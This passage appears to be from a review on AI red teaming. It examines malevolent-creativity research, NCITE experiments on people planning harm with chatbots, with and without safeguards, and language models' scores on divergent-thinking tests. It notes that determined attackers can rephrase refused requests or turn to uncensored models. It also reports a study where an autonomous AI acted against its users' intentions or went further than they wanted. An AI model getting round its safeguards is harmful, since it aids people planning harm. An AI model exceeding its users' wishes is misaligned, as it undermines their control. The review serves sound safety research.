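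In both studies, people with higher general creativity tended to have more original revenge ideas if they consumed little or moderate amounts of true crime, but not if they were among the heaviest consumers. The researchers suggest that repetitive stories may leave people stuck on common ideas, or that many fans are motivated by empathy or a wish to protect themselves.

These results count somewhat against the idea that exposure to crime is enough. Exposure could still explain the police results, because a podcast about a murder is very different from years of searching cells for hidden phones. An officer learns which tricks work and has a practical reason to remember them. The researchers also didn't ask how original the true-crime stories were, so the fans may have heard mostly about ordinary violence.

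### What the prison study means for choosing testers

The Oradea study does not support recruiting former offenders to red teams as a general rule, since the prisoners did no better than the public. It gives only weak support for recruiting police officers. They averaged about half an idea more than the prisoners across six scenarios, but scores within each group varied much more than that, so a recruiter could infer very little about a person's inventiveness from their profession.

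The study also can't show that former offenders have nothing to offer. Prisons hold only criminals who were caught, so the most inventive ones may be missing. Only 11 of the prisoners whose test answers counted were there for deception or bribery, the category closest to the frauds that interest an AI red team. Someone who had run a telephone scam would know how victims respond and where the money goes, but none of the six scenarios let him use that knowledge. A recruiter who wants specialist knowledge, whether from offenders or police officers, needs evidence other than an MCT score.

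### From having an idea to wanting to carry it out

Even if offenders had scored higher, the test would not show what anyone will do. Scores correlate only weakly with self-reported malevolent creativity (0.14 to 0.36), and even this may overstate the connection. Ceballos and colleagues found that students who reported more past malevolent behaviour had more ideas that were both harmful and original, even after controlling for narcissism and other traits. But they warn that overlap between the two measures could inflate the link, because the questionnaire covers thoughts of revenge and the test involves coming up with ideas for revenge.

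People can also score highly for reasons unrelated to how they behave. They may want to please the experimenter, or enjoy thinking about forbidden things when nothing can go wrong. Revenge fantasies are common in the general population, but retaliation is much rarer.

In two of its earlier studies, the Graz group had asked volunteers whether they would carry out their ideas in real life. It published the answers in *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity*. Of the 107 people in the first sample, 18.7 per cent said yes. In the second sample, who were all women, 7.1 per cent did. The article puts the size of the second sample at 79 and its *Supplementary Materials* at 74, but either way only five or six women said yes.

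In the first sample, the people who said no had scored higher on the test. Their ideas were more numerous, more malevolent and more original, with large differences of about one standard deviation on each measure. The reason may simply be that each volunteer was answering about a different list of ideas. Someone whose only idea was to stop doing the neighbour favours could easily say yes, while someone who had imagined setting fire to the flat would say no and would also have scored higher for malevolence and probably for originality. To test whether inventive people are less dangerous, researchers would have to ask everyone about the same ideas. The second sample can't answer the question, because too few women said yes for a comparison.

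A single yes-or-no answer also doesn't show the circumstances in which people might act. The researchers asked the 160 people from the first true-crime study how likely they would be to carry out the ideas in each of ten circumstances, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average was 4.11 if the wrongdoer had also hurt the participant's family or friends, 3.71 if the wrongdoer showed no remorse, and 2.54 if the wrongdoer was not close to the participant. So people who reject revenge in general may find it much more acceptable when they imagine a particular reason.

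People with higher test scores gave somewhat higher ratings when the target was not close to them (a correlation of 0.21) and when they were sure of avoiding consequences (0.17). Both conditions are common in online crime. But these correlations are small, and the researchers examined many correlations, so some may be due to chance. The participants were also predicting their own behaviour in situations they had never faced.

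Nguyen, Walters and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Target Personification Influences the Positive Emotional Link* that thinking of something new and harmful can put people in a good mood, and that this mood makes carrying out the idea more appealing. In one task, participants devised ways to damage a rival university's image and rated how much they wanted to carry out their plans. Across three studies with 126, 296 and 214 people, the correlation between malevolent creativity and the desire to carry out the ideas ranged from −0.10 to 0.29.

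The proposed effect of mood appeared only partly in the first study but fully in the second. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that this was because the target in the second study seemed more human. The third study supported this explanation, as thinking of harmful ideas increased the desire to act, through positive emotions, only when people saw the target as human-like. They proposed the explanation after seeing the first two sets of results, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the third study. If the explanation is right, the effect might apply less to someone who attacks a bank or a website than to someone with a personal enemy. The studies also measured only the desire to act, not whether people acted.

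### Links with actual misconduct

Asking about past behaviour avoids some of these problems. The 107 volunteers in the first Graz sample also completed a 58-item questionnaire about misconduct at high school and during the past month, including crime, drug use, bullying and bad driving. Total malevolent creativity was not significantly correlated with misconduct at high school (0.11) or during the past month (0.10). Its correlation with criminality was slightly higher, at 0.18, but also not significant.

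The researchers calculated 44 correlations between test scores and misconduct. Six were significant, where chance alone would produce about two, and five of those six involved malevolence, or how harmful the ideas were. According to the *Supplementary Materials*, people who reported more criminality had more malevolent ideas on average (a correlation of 0.24) and slightly more original ones (0.21). More malevolent ideas also went with more drug use and more misconduct at school. This fits personality research, where unpleasant traits predict harmful behaviour better than original ideas do.

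The misconduct scales were unreliable, though, with a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.39 for minor crime and 0.38 for bullying, and unreliable measures usually make real relationships look weaker. Misconduct is also an imperfect measure of malevolent innovation, because most shoplifting and reckless driving isn't original, and much of it isn't intended to hurt anyone. A person could be inventive at causing harm and still answer "never" to most of the questions. The results therefore don't show that the MCT fails to predict creative harm in real life. Researchers have not yet found a good way to measure such harm, and they can't ethically encourage volunteers to commit it.

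### What terrorist organisations add

Research on terrorism starts from acts people have carried out. Gill, Horgan and colleagues (2013), in *Malevolent Creativity in Terrorist Organizations*, describe terrorist groups as both imitative and innovative. Other researchers had modelled in detail how tactics spread between groups but had paid much less attention to where new tactics come from. Gill and colleagues drew on organisational psychology to set out what prompts innovation and which features make a group more innovative. They illustrated this framework with historical cases, which show that it can describe past attacks but don't test whether it can predict new ones.

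Later work by Samuel Hunter and others looked back at creative attacks to see what had moved groups from ideas to action. According to the summary in *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity*, the factors that affect a group's willingness to act include mental fixation, deference to authority, competition, and a belief that the group must act to survive. Networks and expertise affect its ability to act. None of these factors is a talent for original ideas. A group may never attempt a brilliant plan if it lacks expertise. Even an ordinary plan can do great damage when the group has money, contacts and skilled members.

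The MCT leaves out nearly all of this. Its volunteers don't need equipment or accomplices, and nobody can refuse to help them. Real plans that need money or several people also need supporters, and originality might help win them over. In the Graz pilot, 21 students endorsed the creative versions of aggressive acts more than the plain ones and were more willing to share them on social media, but average endorsement rose only from 1.84 to 1.95 on a six-point scale. That difference is far too small to show that an inventive plan would gain serious support, and approving of a prank online takes much less commitment than joining a plot.

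Other researchers have tried to measure the creativity of attacks directly. *Measuring Tactical Innovation in Terrorist Attacks* (Logan, Ligon and Derrick, 2019) analysed a sample of attacks and found three dimensions of innovation: novelty, relevance and elegance. These correspond to three of the four criteria that the 2008 paper on terrorism and crime applied to the September 11 attacks. The MCT has no equivalent score for relevance. *Constraints to malevolent innovation in terrorist attacks*, by Logan, Damadzic and colleagues, used a large set of attacks coded for creativity to study what limits innovation, including weapon and target characteristics.

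Laboratory tests collect ideas that nobody carries out, and attack records contain little about the ideas that groups considered and dropped. Researchers therefore cannot tell from either source what proportion of original harmful ideas people attempt, or how the attempted ones differ from the rest. Researchers who study only successful attacks may also find fixation and strong networks in every case, without knowing how many groups had both and did nothing new. A terrorist organisation is a poor model for a lone fraudster, who has no leader or cause.

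### Ideas that nobody would pursue

Scores only weakly predict behaviour, which is partly an advantage for a red team, because it needs testers who can think of harmful ideas but are unlikely to act on them. The Graz volunteers who scored highly but rejected their own ideas are close to that description. The comparison with prisoners also matters less to a red team, because an idea is equally useful whether it came from a burglar, a police officer or a student.

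If the team has collected a hundred ideas but has time to investigate only ten, investigating one that no real attacker would bother with means leaving out one that somebody might try. Malevolent creativity tests give little help with this choice because they don't score feasibility, cost or gain. Asking the testers whether they would carry out an idea doesn't solve the problem either, because a student's reluctance to hurt a neighbour is very weak evidence of what someone who makes a living from fraud would do.

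The terrorism research suggests looking at what an attacker would need, such as expertise, contacts and a reason to prefer the new method to a familiar one. Those needs are probably a better guide than the personality of whoever thought of the idea. But an AI system might supply some of the expertise that people used to lack, so a red team that dismissed every idea beyond an unskilled attacker's reach could miss misuse that the system makes possible.

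Dropping an idea just because few people would pursue it would also be a mistake. One determined person may be enough to cause serious harm, and others may copy whatever works, as terrorist groups have done. Records of past AI misuse can show which ideas people have already pursued, but not whether an untried idea is unattractive or hasn't occurred to anyone yet.

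## Experiments on people devising harmful ideas with AI help

The people who took these tests could draw only on their own knowledge. AI systems can now supply much of what a person doesn't know, which might change the harmful ideas people come up with. The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, has run several experiments on this with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. Samuel Hunter, the psychologist who studied what moves terrorist groups from ideas to action, leads the work with Joel Elson, who specialises in technology for collaboration.

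The centre began with a review, *Examining Artificial Intelligence and its Role in Malevolent Creativity and Innovation* (d'Amato, Scott and colleagues, February 2024), which aimed to prepare security agencies for new threats that people might devise with AI. In a later report, *AI-Driven Malevolent Creativity*, Hunter and Elson (2025) explain the main worry, which is that language models can pull together large amounts of information, so what attackers already know may no longer limit what they can plan.

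### A prank on a rival team

NCITE has published the most detail about the experiment that Theobald and colleagues presented as a poster in June 2024. They recruited 180 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online studies. Participants read about a fictional rival team that posed a social threat to them, and had to come up with a prank to play on it. They had five minutes to gather information before describing their prank in detail. Sixty-four participants could use a chatbot similar to ChatGPT. Another 47 typed questions to an avatar, a virtual character that answered out loud. The other 69 had no AI, only a digital notebook for jotting down ideas.

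The rival team reflects the centre's interest in conflict between groups. *Malevolent Creativity as Parochial Altruism?* (2023) argues that people may think up new ways of harming outsiders to benefit their own group, even at some risk to themselves. A study of 307 students partly supported this. Extremists' motives are closer to group loyalty than to the MCT's quarrels with neighbours and roommates. Participants in the prank task give one idea rather than a list, as in the version of the MCT used in the Romanian prison.

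Theobald and colleagues rated the pranks for originality, quality and harm. They expected access to AI to raise all three. They also expected these ratings to be higher when people used the AI to gather information, generate ideas or evaluate them. The results did not clearly support most of these predictions.

| What the researchers expected to raise originality, quality and harm | What the poster reports |
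|---|---|
| Having access to AI | Pranks were less harmful with either AI tool than with the notebook |
| Using AI to gather information | Pranks were more original, but chatbot users' pranks were of lower quality than avatar users' |
| Using AI to generate ideas | No increase; people who used the chatbot this way were in a less positive mood |
| Using AI to evaluate ideas | Pranks were more harmful when people used the chatbot |

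The poster gives no averages, effect sizes or p-values, so readers can't tell whether these differences were large or barely detectable. It also doesn't report who rated the pranks or how well the raters agreed.

The groups were fairly small. By a rough calculation, comparing the 64 chatbot users with the 69 notebook users would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, but would often miss a smaller one. AI may therefore have affected originality without the researchers detecting it. Some experiments on ordinary creativity are much larger. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a review and meta-analysis, includes one with 844 participants and another with 1,250.

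The number of predictions is also a problem. Four hypotheses about three outcomes make 12 predictions. If AI had no effect on any outcome, 12 independent tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 would still have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result. The researchers also looked for differences between the chatbot and the avatar, which made a false positive more likely. The individual findings are best treated as leads for larger studies.

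### Why the notebook group's pranks were more harmful

Theobald and colleagues conclude that publicly available AI "prevented harmful ideation". The obvious explanation is the AI's safeguards. Companies train their chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so a participant who asked for help with something cruel may have received a refusal or a milder suggestion, and then settled for a milder prank.

But the result has other possible explanations. People with a chatbot spent some of the five minutes typing questions and reading answers, while people with a notebook could spend all of it thinking about the rival team. A chatbot may suggest jokes because it associates the word "prank" with harmless fun, whether or not it has safeguards. People may also hold back when something answers them, as they would with a stranger.

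The poster also says the researchers assigned people to the three groups, but not whether they did so at random. If they did, the uneven group sizes could easily be due to chance. But if more people dropped out of the avatar group than the notebook group, those who stayed might have differed from those who left.

An experiment could distinguish between some of these explanations by adding a group that uses a chatbot without safeguards. This chatbot would take just as long to use and would draw on the same jokes, so if its users' pranks were as harmful as the notebook group's, safeguards would be the likely cause of the difference.

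If the finding holds up, red teamers who brainstorm with an ordinary chatbot might come up with milder ideas than they would without one. This is far from certain, because they know they are looking for serious harm and can ignore mild suggestions. More harmful ideas also aren't necessarily more original, and red teams are mainly short of original ones.

### Asking an AI for information or for an opinion

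The results on how people used the AI are harder to interpret, because participants seem to have decided for themselves what to use it for. People who asked the chatbot to evaluate their ideas came up with more harmful pranks. The chatbot's feedback may have made the pranks more harmful, or people who already had a harmful prank in mind may have been more likely to ask for an opinion on it.

Hunter has since given a reason to take the first possibility seriously. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Hunter describes models without safeguards that cheerfully praise violent plans, and worries about how this praise might affect someone with no other social contact. The experiment doesn't show that this happened. Its chatbot resembled ordinary ChatGPT, which would probably not have praised an openly cruel prank but might well have helped someone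 improve a prank that seemed harmless.

The link between gathering information and originality has the same weakness, because more inventive people may have asked more questions. If the information did help, this would support the view that people's knowledge limits the harms they can think of.

Theobald and colleagues go further and conclude that AI is not more creative than people and can't replace human creativity. Their experiment can't support this because they rated only the pranks that people submitted and had no ideas from an AI working alone to compare them with. Other researchers have studied that question directly by giving language models creativity tests.

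A better experiment would tell each participant what to use the AI for. NCITE's *Malevolent Creativity* (September 2025), a project summary, describes a plan for one. The researchers would ask some people to use AI to look things up and others to let it think of the ideas. If the researchers assigned people at random, any difference between the groups would be much easier to attribute to how each group used the AI.

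### AI tools with and without safeguards

Hunter and Elson's March 2025 report describes a set of studies on "constrained" and "unconstrained" language models, which differ in how far ethical guidelines restrict their answers. They found that the constrained tool suppressed harmful ideas. The abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes. Some of the evidence may come from the prank experiment, since both involve a response to a social threat, so the two publications shouldn't be counted as independent confirmation of each other.

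The abstract also leaves unclear what the researchers compared the constrained tool with, which affects what the finding means. Suppose pranks averaged 3 on a scale of harm with a notebook, 2 with a constrained chatbot and 3 with an unconstrained one. Safeguards would then be preventing harmful ideas that people could have had without AI. If the averages were 3, 3 and 4, the constrained chatbot would make no difference and the unconstrained one would make people's ideas more harmful. The constrained chatbot's users have less harmful ideas than the unconstrained one's in both cases, but AI adds to the danger only in the second. The prank experiment offers limited support for the first pattern, because its notebook group had more harmful ideas than either AI group.

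Hunter and Elson conclude that safeguards "can prevent attacks from being planned". That is far too strong a conclusion to draw from an experiment in which volunteers respond to an imaginary threat. A volunteer has only the tool that the researchers provide and no reason to keep trying after a refusal, whereas a real attacker can rephrase the request, search elsewhere or use another model. Models without safeguards have also become much easier to obtain, according to Michigan Public. Safeguards could therefore discourage people who are only casually considering an attack but do little to stop someone who is determined.

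The centre is now planning or running a more careful test. NCITE's *Malevolent Creativity*, a newer project summary, describes an experiment in which participants do either a malevolent or a neutral task with either a censored or an uncensored AI. The researchers will also analyse what participants type.

The neutral task is important because an uncensored model might be better or worse than a censored one for reasons unrelated to harm. If people have more original ideas with the uncensored model on both tasks, it may just be better for brainstorming. If they do so only on the malevolent task, the lack of safeguards is a more likely explanation. But the summary doesn't mention a group without AI. Without one, the experiment could show which model leads to more harmful ideas, but not whether people would have had the same ideas on their own.

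Another planned experiment varies how agreeable, open and conscientious the AI seems. This could test part of Hunter's concern about encouragement, since an agreeable AI might be more likely to approve of whatever a person suggests. The researchers would still need to separate the effects of the AI's manner from those of its advice, because an AI that seems more open might also suggest stranger ideas.

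### From chatbots to AI agents

AI could help with more than thinking of an idea. *Harnessing Harm*, the 2025 review by d'Amato and colleagues, discusses how AI could affect each stage in the stage model of creativity, from problem construction to planning how to carry out an idea. As a review, it adds no new experiment and can't show how large these effects are.

The later stages matter more as AI systems become agentic, able to plan and act for their users with little supervision. According to d'Amato, Theobald and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agentic AI-Human Collaboration in Malevolent Creativity*, it is unclear how people would work with such systems to cause harm. They studied people who handed malevolently creative planning tasks to an autonomous AI, and what happened when it began to act against the participants' intentions or go further than they wanted.

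In the study, people's trust in the AI and their willingness to act on its output depended heavily on whether it had behaved as they expected. Their desire to carry out a plan varied with what the AI produced, while their trust depended more on attitudes they already had.

These two findings on trust are hard to reconcile, because a single surprise shouldn't change trust very much if trust rests on long-standing attitudes. Perhaps people who already trusted AI kept most of their trust after a surprise, while wary people lost the little they had. The abstract doesn't settle this, and it gives no sample size or effect sizes.

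If unexpected behaviour by agents does put people off, unreliable agents may have provided some accidental protection, because someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid an assistant that might not follow instructions. This protection would weaken as agents became better at following instructions, even if they were no more willing to help with crimes. However, the study measured people's willingness to act, not what they actually did.

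In its September 2025 project summary, NCITE predicted that people with access to agentic or physical AI, such as robots, would have more harmful ideas, and more novel ones, than people without it. The researchers expected this when people felt strongly attached to their group and thought that harming others was justified, whether in defence or attack. They planned to vary both conditions in two experiments.

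Publishing predictions in advance is good practice, particularly after the prank experiment, where AI's effect on harm was the opposite of what the researchers expected. The June 2026 study may belong to this project, but the prediction remains open because the study's abstract doesn't mention group loyalty or justification, or whether people with an agent had more harmful ideas than people without one.

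### How far pranks can stand in for attacks

Researchers can't ask volunteers to plan real attacks, so they need a substitute, such as pranks. But pranks differ from attacks in ways that could change the results. A person can plan a prank in five minutes using common knowledge, while an attacker usually has more to learn, so AI might help little with a prank but a great deal with an attack.

Safeguards could also hinder serious attacks more or less than they hinder pranks in an experiment. A chatbot is more likely to refuse to help with a bomb than with a practical joke, so a prank experiment may understate how much safeguards get in the way. But someone who wants to build a bomb is also likely to try harder to get around them than a volunteer completing a survey. The experiments don't show which difference is larger.

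Evidence from real cases is mixed. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that generative AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient, more accessible and larger in scale. But the article finds only limited evidence that AI fundamentally changes the nature of terrorism.

NCITE's own case research is more alarming. Elson, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Malign Use of AI*, studied ten recent cases and concluded that generative AI had sharply lowered the barriers to propaganda and to tricking people into giving away information or access, among other things. Because every case involved misuse, the study can show how AI helped but not how often people misuse it or how many attempts failed. D'Amato, Boira-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Generation Terrorism*, acknowledge that recorded malicious use of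 agentic AI was still uncommon in December 2025, and they rely partly on hypothetical cases.

These publications don't necessarily contradict one another. AI could make propaganda much cheaper without making terrorists better at inventing attacks. The prank experiment concerns invention, so evidence about propaganda neither confirms nor refutes its results.

The age of the tools is another limitation. Theobald and colleagues presented their poster in June 2024, so their chatbot and avatar were no newer than that. Current models know more, reason better and can work on a task for much longer. They may give more useful information to someone planning harm, but they may also be better at recognising that person's intent. The finding that AI users had less harmful ideas came from particular products with particular safeguards, and it may not apply to the models people use now.

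### What red teams would still need to know

The NCITE experiments measure how AI changes the harmful ideas of study participants. None of the published findings compare testers who brainstorm with AI to equally skilled testers who work without it.

The prank experiment's originality ratings can't fill this gap, because they measure the originality of pranks, not of ways to misuse AI. Participants in these experiments use the AI system to plan harm to somebody else and aren't looking for weaknesses in the system. But when the AI helps with a harmful plan, that help is a form of misuse, so transcripts of the sessions might show red teams what people ask for and when safeguards fail. The planned analysis of participants' prompts could therefore be more useful to red teams than the originality scores, but only if volunteers ask for the same kinds of help as people who intend harm.

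Separate AI sessions might also lead people to the same ideas. If a chatbot gives ten testers similar information, each tester's idea could be more original than it would have been without AI, but the team could come up with fewer distinct ideas. Theobald and colleagues don't report how similar the pranks within each group were.

The centre wants security staff to use its research, and plans to turn some of its findings into tabletop exercises with the Department of Homeland Security. In August 2025 it also published *Opportunities for using generative AI for malevolent creativity information gathering* (d'Amato, Theobald and colleagues, 2025), which gives security staff guidance on simulating malicious use with generative AI. The abstract reports no trial of whether the guidance helps them notice more threats.

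As part of its current project, NCITE also plans a case study report on "novel threat bias", the tendency of security professionals to dismiss unfamiliar attack ideas. Red teams could have the same problem when they decide which ideas to investigate. The report will draw on past cases in which people failed to assess new methods of attack. These cases can show how people came to dismiss a real threat, but to estimate how often this happens, researchers would also need to look at the many strange ideas that professionals were right to dismiss.

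## How language models score on divergent-thinking tests

A red team can also ask a language model to produce ideas, and some researchers have built networks of model agents that brainstorm risks. The value of this approach depends partly on how original the models' ideas are, which researchers have mostly studied by giving models the divergent-thinking tests that psychologists give to people. Recent models do well on these tests, but that is weaker evidence than it seems that they would think of harms missing from an existing list.

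### Ten unrelated words

In 2021 the psychologist Jay Olson and colleagues published the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. Names and technical terms don't count. A computer usually scores only the first seven valid words, so people can make up to three mistakes.

The computer represents each word as an embedding, a long list of numbers derived from how often words appear near each other in a huge collection of web text. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar embeddings. The distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical words and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The score is the average distance across all 21 pairs of the seven words, multiplied by 100.

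In the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*, Olson gives the example that "cat" is close to "dog" but further from "thimble". Suppose the distances, using invented numbers, are 0.20 for cat and dog, 0.85 for cat and thimble, and 0.90 for dog and thimble. The average is 0.65, so the three words would score 65. Replacing "dog" with "hurricane" might change the distances to 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, which would raise the score to 85.

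Researchers score the task in different ways. In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) used all ten words, which make 45 pairs. The 26,585 people in their pooled sample averaged 80.86, with a standard deviation of 6.58.

### Models against 100,000 people

The largest comparison of models with people is *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, published in *Scientific Reports* in January 2026. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues gave the task to a range of models, 500 times each, and compared the scores with those of 100,000 people. OpenAI's GPT-4 beat the human average, and Google's Gemini Pro roughly matched it. In a wider set of models released between January 2023 and June 2025, several beat the average person, but none reached the average of the more creative half of people, and they fell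 further short of the top 10 per cent.

If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half lies at about the 79th percentile. GPT-4 did best at a high "temperature", a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. Its average at that setting was 85.6, which was higher than 72 per cent of people's scores but below the average of the top half.

The wording of the prompt also affected scores. Every model scored lower when the researchers asked for any ten words, without requiring them to be different. GPT-4's score rose when the prompt asked for words with varied etymologies and fell when it asked for opposites, because opposites such as "light" and "darkness" have fairly similar embeddings.

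### How much one model varies between runs

Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, in *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?*, a 2025 study from the University of Essex and institutions in Berlin, looked at how consistent each model was. They tested 14 models between 25 February and 3 March 2025:

- GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3-mini from OpenAI
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic
- Gemini Pro from Google
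- Grok 2 and Grok beta from xAI
- Llama 3.3, Mistral Nemo, Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5
- two versions of DeepSeek-R1

The models, all now at least 21 months old, each did the Divergent Association Task 100 times in separate sessions. On average, their answers scored better than 60 per cent of people's, but single answers ranged from the bottom 1 per cent to the top 1 per cent. Much of that range came from differences between models. Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 and Grok beta averaged above the 80th percentile, while the smaller DeepSeek model averaged only the 23rd. But most models varied a lot from one run to the next, and only Llama beat the average person every time. GPT-4.5 fell below the human average in 6 of its 100 runs.

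The models were more alike on the alternate uses task, where an automatic system rated the originality of their answers. Every model beat the average person, with mean percentiles between 66 and 78, but only 3 of 1,061 responses (0.28 per cent) reached the top 10 per cent of human performance. That threshold rests on about 15 of the 151 people in the comparison group, so the exact percentage is uncertain. Within each model, the best response was about 25 percentile points above the worst. A red team that judged a model by a single run could therefore rate it much too high or too low.

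Haase and colleagues also found no sign that models had become more creative over the previous 18 to 24 months. Part of their evidence is that GPT-4o averaged 77.3 on the word task, well below the scores other researchers reported for GPT-4 in 2023. But GPT-4o and GPT-4 are different models, and differences in method can have large effects on scores. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues later got an average of 84.5 from GPT-4o in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026), using different instructions and higher temperatures. Compared with human scores, 77.3 is slightly below average, while 84.5 is at about the 83rd percentile.

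### Results for newer models

The finding that models can't match the more creative half of people already looks out of date for the word task. Schapiro and colleagues tested 55 models, and the best, GPT-5.4, averaged 91.7. Their human comparison average was 78.4, with a standard deviation of 6.4, so GPT-5.4 scored about two standard deviations higher. That would put the model in roughly the top 2 per cent of people, or the top 5 per cent if we use the higher human average from Zhuo and colleagues.

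Zhuo and colleagues published the most recent results, in October 2026. They tested 35 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi 2.6, and collected 700 answers from each. Larger models generally scored higher, but the benefit of extra size shrank as models grew. The same pattern appeared when the models wrote film plots. The researchers had to use estimated sizes for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, but the pattern remained when they left those models out.

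In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) combined 67 sets of creativity tasks, covering areas such as brainstorming, humour and science, and tested 83 models on them. On five tasks that people had also done, the best person still beat the best model. None of these studies includes the models released in autumn 2026, so the gap may have narrowed or closed since.

### What the scores predict

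A test that is valid for people may not be valid for models. Schapiro and colleagues illustrate this with a simple program that starts with a random noun and keeps adding whichever noun is furthest from those it already has. It averages 94.1, well above both people and language models, though nobody would call it creative. A language model might score well by using a similar shortcut or by having memorised a list of distant words. Published tests may also be in a model's training data. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) cites a case in which GPT-3 reproduced answers from psychology journals and test manuals.

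Schapiro and colleagues compared models' scores on four short tests with the same models' results on seven benchmarks of creative work. The first version of the paper, *Assessing the Creativity of Large Language Models* (May 2026), concluded that human creativity tests had limited power to predict what models can do. The later version reports that the Divergent Association Task predicted creative writing fairly well, with correlations of 0.49, 0.76 and 0.61 on three writing benchmarks. It did not significantly predict how well models generated scientific ideas (0.23) or how much their answers varied when they were given the same open-ended prompt repeatedly (0.30 and 0.06 on two benchmarks).

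The researchers also checked whether the tests measured anything beyond general ability, since a model that is better at everything will probably write better stories too. They used a standard knowledge and reasoning benchmark to predict each creative result, then correlated the test scores with the part of the result that the benchmark did not predict. The word task still correlated with writing, at 0.39, 0.53 and 0.68 on the three writing benchmarks. The correlation for the Remote Associates Test, which asks for one word that connects three others, fell almost to zero on two of those benchmarks and was no longer significant on any.

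This check is hard to pass because one of the writing benchmarks correlates at 0.87 with general ability. Even a test that predicted that benchmark's results perfectly could correlate at only about 0.49 (the square root of 1 − 0.87²) with the part of the scores that general ability doesn't explain. Also, only 25 and 27 models had results on the two benchmarks of variety, and with samples that small, a correlation must reach about 0.4 to be significant. The study therefore can't rule out a modest link between the word task and variety, although the higher of the two correlations fell to −0.01 after the researchers controlled for general ability.

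Beaty and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about measuring creativity in models. Models that did well in one of their six areas tended to do well in the others, and a single underlying factor accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variation. This is compatible with Schapiro and colleagues' conclusion, because models may well have a general creative ability that an average over 67 sets of tasks captures but a list of ten words measures poorly.

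A more basic problem for someone looking for misuse pathways is that the ten words don't have to be about anything, whereas a harmful idea has to fit a purpose and a setting. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) changed the task so that the words must also relate to a cue word, and found that smaller model families often scored as the most creative. In Schapiro and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4 scored higher than the much older GPT-3.5 on the original task (91.7 to 78.9) but lower on the version with cues (68.6 to 72.7). The new version isn't clearly a better test, however, since its scores had almost no relation to two of the three writing benchmarks and no significant relation to the third.

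Tests of generating ideas also don't show whether a model can pick out the good ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Delivers Creative Output but Struggles with Thinking Processes*, compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with Chinese volunteers. On the alternate uses task, raters found the models' ideas more novel than people's but rated those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less appropriate, a rating that covered value and feasibility. The models were also worse than people at choosing the most creative idea from a set. All three models are old, and newer ones may choose better. But a red team that lets a model filter its own ideas relies on an ability that the word task doesn't measure.

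### High scores and repeated ideas

The Divergent Association Task scores each answer by comparing the words within it, so it does not measure repetition across answers. A model that gave the same ten well-chosen words in each of 40 runs could average 90, while a model that never repeated a word, and so produced 400 different ones, might average only 80.

Real models come close to the first case. Schapiro and colleagues counted the words that three models used in 40 answers (400 words in total) at the lowest of three temperatures.

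| Model | Rank among 55 models | Most repeated word | Different words out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | "quasar", in 39 of 40 answers | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | "justice", in 40 of 40 | 131 |
| Command R+ | 14 | "galaxy", in 7 of 40 | 351 |

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues saw the same thing in older models. GPT-4-turbo used "ocean" in more than 90 per cent of its answers, whereas people's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4 per cent of theirs. The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets one model against 100,000 people with different lives. A red team that runs one model many times also gets all its answers from a single source, so it can't treat 40 runs as 40 testers.

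Training seems to be part of the cause. Before companies release a model, they usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Schapiro and colleagues compared five models before and after this step. The average score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, but the number of different words in 40 answers fell from 296 to 97. Training that favours good answers can lead a model to repeat a few of them, which improves the typical answer but makes the answers less varied.

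Raising the temperature, which makes the output more random, doesn't reliably reduce repetition. It did in GPT-4, but GPT-5.4 used "quasar" in all 40 answers at the highest setting and produced only 99 different words.

Repetition matters much more to a red team trying to find what a list omits than to someone who needs one good slogan, because the first slogan may be excellent. A repeated idea adds nothing to the red team's search, however original it was the first time. A model may also favour answers that are common in its training text, which could include published hazard taxonomies. If so, its most frequent ideas would be the most likely to be on the list already, and its rarer ones would be more useful.

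It is uncertain how far this applies to misuse ideas, because a model could describe many different plans using similar words. The benchmarks of variety are closer to brainstorming because they use open-ended requests, and on one of them more capable models tended to give less varied answers (variety had a correlation of −0.59 with general ability). The word counts come from separate sessions, in which the model had no record of its earlier answers, so they don't show how much it would repeat itself within one long session.

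### No malevolent creativity scores for models

No published study appears to have given a language model the MCT or any other test of malevolent creativity. A search of arXiv found none, though it did not cover psychology journals. None of the six areas in Beaty and colleagues' benchmark concerns harmful ideas.

Scores on the general tests are a poor substitute for MCT scores. The two were only partly related among the volunteers in Graz, and nobody knows whether even that much holds for models. Safeguards would also make a model's MCT score hard to interpret, because a model that refused to suggest any revenge would score zero regardless of what it could have thought of.

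## Imagined attackers and threat cards in security planning

Creativity tests measure how well a person or a language model comes up with ideas, while security planners use creative methods to help ordinary teams notice threats they would otherwise miss. Some of these methods are older than chatbot red teaming, and one study with more than 250 participants compared two of them with a checklist.

### A mythical adversary for security officers

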